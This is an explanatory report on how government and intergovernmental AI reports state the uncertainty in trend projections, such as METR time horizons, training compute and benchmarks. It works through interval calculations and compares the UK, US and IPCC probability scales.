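# Communicating extrapolation uncertainty in government and intergovernmental AI reports

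## The trends, the reports and the kinds of uncertainty

Governments and intergovernmental bodies publish reports on artificial intelligence partly to help officials prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Much of what these reports offer about the future relies on extrapolation, in which the writers take a trend that researchers have measured for some years and extend it into the future. The result is a projection, a statement of what follows if the trend holds. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds how likely the trend is to hold. Every projection could be wrong by some amount and for some reason, and a report can state that uncertainty, understate it or omit it.

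One widely used projection extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems could complete well-specified software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. If the trend continued, systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2030 figure follows from the doubling time. Seven doublings take 49 months and multiply the length by 128, so 30 minutes at the end of 2025 becomes 64 hours, or eight working days, in early 2030.

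The extrapolation to eight days depends on three assumptions. The first is that the pace holds for four years, which requires developers to keep finding enough money, chips, electricity, data and ideas. The second is that the test tasks resemble work that people want done, but Bengio and colleagues note that they lack "messy" features such as incomplete information, resource constraints and other agents to coordinate with. The third is that an 80% success rate is good enough, which it probably is not in many professions if the system works unsupervised. The trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and its pace has quickened. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised the possibility that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable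 Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on METR's chart before its November 2026 update.

### What the three trends measure

Official reports mostly extrapolate training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, says that it grew by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, which is nearly sixfold a year. Bengio and colleagues report growth of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models and estimate that the largest training runs have now passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply that figure by roughly 3,000.

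Compute is an input, so projecting its growth does not by itself show what models will be able to do. Forecasters link the two using scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's error at predicting the next word of a text falls by a predictable amount as developers add compute and data. Average scores across many tests also rise fairly predictably, but particular abilities do not, and the UK government conceded in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict which new ones a larger model would gain. Officials still want compute projections because they have to plan for things that depend on compute, such as electricity supply. On current growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity.

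A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. FrontierMath, a typical benchmark, is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. The best systems scored under 2% on it when it appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 25% the following year. Governments use such scores to see when models reach a level that matters for security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares them with people who have doctorates in biology and chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models overtook the biologists on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024.

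Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. As the best models approach that limit, the trend line flattens even if they are still improving, and researchers have to build a harder test with its own scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon to avoid this problem. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

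To measure it, the METR team assembled 170 software and research tasks, from a few seconds of work to many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

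The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Across the 12 leading models in between, it doubled about every 207 days. Horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate. AISI has applied the method to its own cybersecurity tasks and found a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it describes as an upper bound.

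Measuring AI capability in hours of human work appeals to governments because people who have never seen a benchmark can understand it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's update of its AI scenarios for policymakers, uses this measure to show how much had changed. It gives a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, at 50% success. That is a doubling roughly every three months.

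Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Projections are meant to give governments something better than a guess to act on before conclusive data are available.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers several different problems in these reports, and more data would help with only some of them.

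- *Measurement error.* The measured points may themselves be off. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- *Whether the trend continues.* The conditions that produced it may change. If AI companies' revenues disappoint and they cut investment, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially.
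- *Whether a test score predicts real-world performance.* A model may do well on the test and badly at the job. AISI cautions that a perfect score on its self-replication benchmark would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself successfully.
- *Disagreement among experts.* Informed people may read the same evidence differently. Asked whether six years of AI progress could soon fit into two, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", who are skilled generalists, gave 8%.
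- *Developments no one has thought to model.* The projection may leave out something that turns out to matter. A curve of training compute has no place for gains that come from letting a finished model compute for longer at the moment of use, yet these had become a major source of progress by 2026.

These kinds of uncertainty differ greatly in size, and the easiest to calculate is not the largest. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time, which reflects the particular tasks and test runs they happened to have. Their extrapolation to software tasks of one working month gives a date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. But they warn that the chart of this estimate leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, which account for most of their uncertainty. Readers who look only at the error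 bars will therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

The size of the gap between test and workplace is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from METR's benchmark with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years of progress at the seven-month pace. Some of the horizons Naam used were estimated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, but even a much smaller one would far exceed the 95% interval. Kwa and colleagues, however, scored their longer tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. If that holds outside the laboratory, real work lags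 behind the benchmark by a roughly constant factor, and the projected dates move later while the slope stays the same. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would be a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating the trend.

It is hard to give examples of developments that no one has modelled, except in hindsight. GO-Science uses the term "deep uncertainty" when the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and holds that neither more data nor more calculation can resolve it. It therefore writes scenarios, which describe possible futures, usually without giving their probabilities.

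### The documents and whom they speak for

The UK government has published four papers on AI that cannot be cited as its own view. *Frontier AI* was published on 25 October 2023 to inform discussion at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following month. It uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A notice at the front states that the paper is not a government policy position. The paper also does not represent the views of the eight outside experts who reviewed it, since they only supplied comments. Its longer companion, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, is marked "Not a statement of government policy". The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), or Annex C, is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. Its successor, the GO-Science scenarios of June 2026, also carries a disclaimer that it is not policy,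 and it treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope.

The UK commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report belongs to no single government. Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to produce a shared scientific account of the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has chaired the work since. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback. An independent writing team decides the content and makes no policy recommendations. The disclaimer in the 2026 edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting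 government. The Chair is still ultimately responsible for it.

AISI's trends report differs in that it comes from a government institute and presents mainly the institute's own measurements. It draws on two years of testing and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute says the report "should not be read as a forecast".

Only the National Risk Register sets out the UK government's own assessment. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, describes it as the external version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The government published the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) in January 2025 and the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July 2026. Officials score each listed emergency for likelihood and impact. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government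 explains that it does not score AI as a whole this way because it classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that it assesses separately. The register is for emergency planners and businesses, who need to know what to prepare for more than they need a trend line.

### The forms a caveat can take

A caveat is any wording that limits a claim. The documents above contain at least six forms of it.

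| Form | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Experts see a 50% chance that models will solve 75% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Range | Algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year | Bengio and colleagues |
| Condition | Systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030 "if this trend continues" | Bengio and colleagues |
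| Limit of scope | The 12-hour horizon "does not imply equivalent autonomy across real world domains" | GO-Science |
| Attribution | The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is "according to METR" | GO-Science |
| Opposing view | Many researchers, perhaps most, do not expect AI to match humans generally within twenty years | UK government |

Reports often give probabilities in words, using caveats such as "likely". These words have a definite meaning only if the writers tie them to a probability yardstick, a published table that matches such phrases to numbers.

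Each form suits some kinds of uncertainty and not others. A range works well for measurement error. A writer can use a condition to warn that the trend may not continue, but it doesn't indicate how likely that is. Doubts about whether a test resembles real work call for a limit of scope, which a wider range cannot replace. An opposing view shows that experts disagree, and is more useful when the writer names the positions and gives the reasons. Attribution is the weakest of the six because it identifies who made the estimate but not how far to trust it. For developments that no one has modelled, a writer can do little more than admit the gap or offer scenarios.

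The position of a caveat also affects whether it is quoted. "Not a statement of government policy" and "should not be read as a forecast" apply to the whole document, but they appear at the front or in a note on how to read the report. A minister's speechwriter or a journalist who quotes one sentence from the middle leaves them out. An "if" inside that sentence is more likely to be quoted with it.

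## Calculating the range around a trend projection

METR's time horizons are a good case for illustrating how to calculate the range around a trend projection, because METR has published its method, its data and several corrections.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues began by working out how long people take to do each of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 are software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For three successes, that is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. One very slow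 time distorts the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the team had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

This method ignores failed attempts, and people failed at the longer tasks almost half the time (286 of 558 attempts succeeded). ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

When the models attempt the tasks, the team counts an attempt as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. It then fits the success curve, with its 50% horizon h and slope β, to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula for reading any other success rate off the same curve:

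h<sub>p</sub> = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

At 80% success the bracket equals one quarter, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. A lower β means a shallower curve and a wider gap between the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Quoting a horizon for that model without the success rate leaves the reader unsure by a factor of ten. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that, on the original trend, AI systems can do at 80% success what they could do at 50% success 14 months earlier.

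Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval around a horizon by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. They built 10,000 artificial datasets by drawing at random from their own data, first families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual runs. They put each item back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once in an artificial dataset and others not at all. They recalculated the horizon for each dataset and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

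The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. The slope is more reliable than any single horizon estimate because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the horizons changed considerably more.

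### How the fitting period changes the answer

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also compared fits that start in different years.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
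| METR, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| METR, 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| METR, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| METR, 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| METR, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

The interval for 2019–2025 on the original tasks starts at 162 days, and the interval since 2023 on the enlarged set ends at 161. Both are correct for what they measure, but a reader who saw only one would think the values in the other very unlikely.

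Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, which made the line steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But progress itself also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, and that its own index of benchmark results began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

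Fitting the trend only to more recent AI models captures the current pace but leaves fewer data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for their 2024–2025 trend and expressed low confidence in it.

Adding tasks narrows the interval for an individual model. When METR enlarged its task set, the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). The interval is still wide, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

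By the spring of 2026, even the enlarged task set was too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has included a warning since May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

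The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse on tasks METR gave them that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Projecting the horizon to 2030

Once someone has chosen a doubling time, the projection takes one line:

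H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/d</sup>

H<sub>0</sub> is the horizon at the baseline date t<sub>0</sub>, d is the doubling time, and H(t) is the projected horizon at date t. Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success, which is used here as H<sub>0</sub>, with December 2025 as t<sub>0</sub>. If d is seven months, the horizon doubles 8.6 times in the 60 months to December 2030, which multiplies it by 380, to 190 hours.

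The table repeats the calculation for two other doubling times, and for baselines half as long and twice as long. METR estimates that the choice of tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The 12-month row represents a marked slowdown, like one that a shortage of chips or money might cause.

| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2030 | From 15 minutes | From 30 minutes | From 60 minutes |
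|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 7 months | 8.6 | 95 hours | 190 hours | 380 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16.7 | 26,000 hours | 52,000 hours | 104,000 hours |

The result changes by a factor of four across a row and by a factor of about 3,250 down a column. At a seven-month doubling time, uncertainty about the baseline would produce the larger spread only if the horizon in December 2025 could be anywhere from two and a half minutes to 137 hours.

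An error in the starting horizon, H<sub>0</sub>, multiplies every later value by the same factor, while an error in the doubling time, d, compounds with each doubling. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and at one doubling every 218 days, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

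The 2030 result varies about tenfold even within the published confidence interval for the doubling time d. A doubling time of 240 days gives 98 hours, and one of 166 days gives 1,020 hours.

The 3.6-month row needs more care than the others because it combines a 50% doubling time from METR's newer tasks with an 80% baseline from the older ones. Mixing the success rates may do little harm, since Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Mixing task sets is riskier. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software repairs, horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The row's projected horizon of 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work for one person, is also far beyond the longest task in METR's 228-task set, which takes about 30 hours.

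### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval around a trend line describes how precisely the data locate the line. A prediction interval describes where a new model is likely to fall, and it is wider because individual models scatter around the line. OpenAI's o3, for example, was well above the long-run trend when Kwa and colleagues measured it. For an ordinary straight-line fit, each interval extends this far on either side of the line:

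confidence: k × s × √(1/n + (t − m)²/S)

prediction: k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here n is the number of models, s is their typical scatter around the line, m is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and m. The multiplier k is slightly over 2 for a 95% interval and a dozen models. The extra 1 in the prediction formula accounts for the new model's own scatter, which would remain even with more past data. Both intervals widen as t moves away from m.

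Suppose 12 models, spread evenly over six years, typically lie a factor of 1.5 above or below the trend line. At the end of those six years, the 95% confidence interval is a factor of 1.6 in each direction and the 95% prediction interval is a factor of 2.8. Five years later, the factors are 3.1 and 4.3. A report that gives the confidence interval as the range for next month's model therefore badly understates the uncertainty. The choice matters less for a projection to 2030, because error in the slope then accounts for most of both intervals.

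METR explains its interval for the doubling time as a measure of how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, which makes it a confidence interval. The two-year range that Kwa and colleagues give for the arrival of systems with a horizon of one working month is also, in effect, a confidence interval, because it leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend line. They describe it as an interval for the release date, but they calculated it by randomly altering the data 10,000 times, refitting the line each time and noting when it crossed 167 hours.

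### Doubts that the interval leaves out

Both kinds of interval assume that the analyst has chosen the right kind of curve. METR tested that choice by fitting about ten alternatives to the same results. The reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's record improved but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

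*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar oddity in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. METR responds to such cases by saying that most reasonable curves stay inside its published intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it does not justify quoting a single figure without one.

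Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without making that assumption. They found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes past doublings a weaker guide to future ones. A baseline of 30 minutes is also right at the end of the range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult. However, doublings since that baseline have, if anything, come faster.

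The value of d may also change. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that if such a trend were fitted now, small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Past horizons therefore cannot show where growth will stop, if it does.

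The trend could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, there would be about 18 doublings by December 2030 instead of nearly nine, and the formula would reach infinity after 70 months. The usual reason to expect this kind of speed-up is that AI may accelerate AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If these estimates are right, a doubling time fitted to past models is too long for the next few years.

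Finally, the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave their contractors some real repairs from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintain it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is thus closer to a day's work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 5 to 18 equals 16 to 29 months of progress, and more test runs would not reduce that difference.

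### Compounding compute and efficiency

Ranges for training compute and algorithmic efficiency widen in the same way. A quantity that grows g-fold each year grows g<sup>5</sup>-fold in five years. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, so the same performance requires that much less compute. Over five years, the low estimate compounds to a 32-fold gain in efficiency and the high estimate to a 7,776-fold gain, so a threefold difference in the yearly rate becomes a 243-fold difference in the result.

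The same edition of the *International AI Safety Report* puts the saving at "10-100x less compute by 2030", which over five years means gains of 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. Only the bottom of the annual range fits this projection. The top, compounded over five years, gives a saving 78 times the report's upper figure. Both statements can be right if efficiency gains slow down or if the two figures measure different things, but readers need to know which explanation applies. The high end is not a fringe estimate, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which combines many benchmarks on one scale, estimates gains of about sixfold a year.

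How far to widen a range also depends on what the range represents. If "two to six" describes a constant but unknown annual rate, the right five-year range is 32 to 7,776. If the rate varies independently from year to year, high and low years partly cancel out. Treating two to six as a 90% interval for each year then gives a five-year range of roughly 150 to 1,700, which is narrower but still entirely above 100.

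The baseline for compute is also uncertain, because companies seldom publish it and outsiders have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a later clarification that this includes training after the initial pretraining. Because the figure covers only most of the models, the strongest ones may have used more.

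If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute threefold, correcting the error would delay a projection by only about eight months at fivefold annual growth. Overestimating only the recent models would distort the projection more, because it changes the slope. Suppose that estimates show fivefold annual growth over four years, but the final estimate is three times too high. The true rate is then 3.8-fold a year, and five more years at that rate multiply compute by about 790, roughly a quarter of the increase at the fivefold rate.

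The same correction raises the efficiency estimate. If a model reached its known scores with a third of the compute that outsiders assumed, its algorithms must have been three times as efficient as they thought. Kaplan's account fits this, since it credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Because errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other, a writer who multiplies the highest compute figure by the highest efficiency figure to get an upper limit on progress will produce too wide a range.

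A compute projection should also specify which operations it counts. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers have since relied more on other methods, such as generating synthetic data and training one model on another's outputs. Regulators' definitions often leave out the compute these methods use.

### What to print beside a projection

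A report should print at least the baseline date, the success rate, the fitting period, the range and the condition the projection depends on, with the condition in the same sentence as the projected figure. Readers need the baseline date to check or update the projection. The choice of success rate can change the figure tenfold, and the choice of fitting period can halve the doubling time.

The range needs a label that explains what it covers. Epoch AI does this well in its projection of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. It notes with the chart that the shaded bands are 80% confidence intervals and reflect uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and how compute is divided among models. Readers can infer that the bands leave out whatever differs between Epoch AI's scenarios.

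Because so much depends on d, a second result at another doubling time is worth the extra line. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recommend transparent sensitivity analyses for influential forecasting models, and this is the cheapest kind. A complete entry for the worked example fits in a short paragraph:

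> On METR's software tasks, the 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes in December 2025. A fit to models released from 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). If the 80% horizon keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach about 230 hours by December 2030, with a range of 98 to 1,020 hours. The range includes only the uncertainty in the doubling time that comes from the choice of tasks and test runs. If the doubling time lengthens to 12 months, the 80% horizon will be 16 hours in December 2030.

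## Expressing uncertainty in words, numbers and charts

Suppose an official has projected that the 80% time horizon will reach about 230 hours by December 2030, with a range of 98 to 1,020 hours. The official can express the uncertainty in at least six ways:

- *Verbal probability:* "The horizon is likely to exceed 98 hours."
- *Number:* "There is a 70% chance that the horizon will exceed 98 hours."
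- *Range:* "If the trend continues, the horizon will be between 98 and 1,020 hours."
- *Confidence rating:* "We have low confidence in this projection."
- *Chart:* a line that climbs to 230 hours, with an error bar at the end or a shaded band around it.
- *Statement of ignorance:* "We do not know when the trend will end."

Only the range and the chart come directly from the calculation. A 95% interval that starts at 98 hours implies about a 97% chance of exceeding 98 hours if the trend continues. To lower that to 70%, or to call it "likely", the official has to judge how probable a slowdown is, which cannot be determined from METR's data.

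### Three scales for the same words

British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale and rules for using it.

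| UK probability yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
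| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Officials from different countries may read the same sentence in an intergovernmental AI report differently unless the report prints its own scale. A 60% chance that the time-horizon trend lasts until 2030 is "likely" on the British and American scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's bands overlap, so a 97% chance also counts as "likely" on its scale, though "very likely" would be more informative. On the British scale, calling a 97% chance "likely" would be a mistake.

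The British bands are approximate and have gaps between them, so some estimates have no term. For example, Bengio and colleagues report a 50% chance that models will solve most of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. That is too high for "realistic possibility", which means slightly less than an even chance, and too low for "likely".

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the estimated chance of an outcome, while confidence reflects the strength of the evidence behind that estimate. Suppose an analyst gives each of two events an 80% chance, based on current evidence. The first is that a model with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes will complete a 30-minute task from METR's collection. The second is that the 80% horizon will exceed 40 hours by the end of 2030. The analyst can have high confidence in the first estimate because it rests on repeated runs of the same model on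 similar tasks. The analyst should have low confidence in the second, which rests on a dozen past models and on guesses about money, chips and electricity. Another year of data could easily move the second estimate to 50% or 95% but would hardly change the first.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

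The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. It assigns a level after judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

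The British and IPCC systems would treat the 40-hour horizon differently. A British analyst could call it "highly likely" and add a separate rating of low confidence. An IPCC author should normally have high confidence before giving an event a likelihood, so would probably leave out the 80%. The British approach gives planners a number to work with, but they may forget how weak the evidence is.

Confidence ratings also depend on who assigns them. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that the IPCC's ratings often come from expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat.

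The most useful part of the IPCC guidance for AI report writers is its six levels of precision. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative level their knowledge supports. The right-hand column below applies the levels to AI trends.

| What the authors know | What they should report | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | The state of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level | Which new abilities a larger model will gain |
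| The direction of an effect | Confidence, if possible | Messy real-world tasks are harder for AI than tidy test tasks |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | How much less compute a given performance will need in 2030 |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible, or else confidence | A horizon of 98 to 1,020 hours in December 2030 |
| A probability | The likelihood | The chance that models will reach a set FrontierMath score by 2030 |
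| A full distribution | Percentiles, including the extremes | Simulated dates for a horizon of one working month |

Officials overstate what is known when they use a more precise statement, from lower in the table, than their knowledge supports. If they stop too high in the table, they leave out useful information, for example by writing only "AI progress is uncertain" when they could have calculated a range.

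### How readers interpret probability words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

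The volunteers interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. When the text contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although the IPCC defines it as less than 10%. Printing a range beside the term lowered the median to 17% and reduced the share of all estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. The table of definitions helped much less. For the four main terms, only 13.5% of the ranges given by volunteers who could open the table lay entirely within the definitions, compared with 6.1% for those who could not.

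A larger study repeated the test with 25 samples in 17 languages and received almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) told the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numbers to the text helped across samples and languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of respondents took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and that adding numbers doubled how often people read the most extreme terms correctly.

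Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions. Cut-offs based on how Americans use the words in daily life matched about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's cut-offs. Part of that gain is automatic, since a wider band for "very likely" counts more answers as correct. The UK yardstick's designers drew on academic research to match ordinary usage, and its "highly likely" starts at 80%, whereas the IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%.

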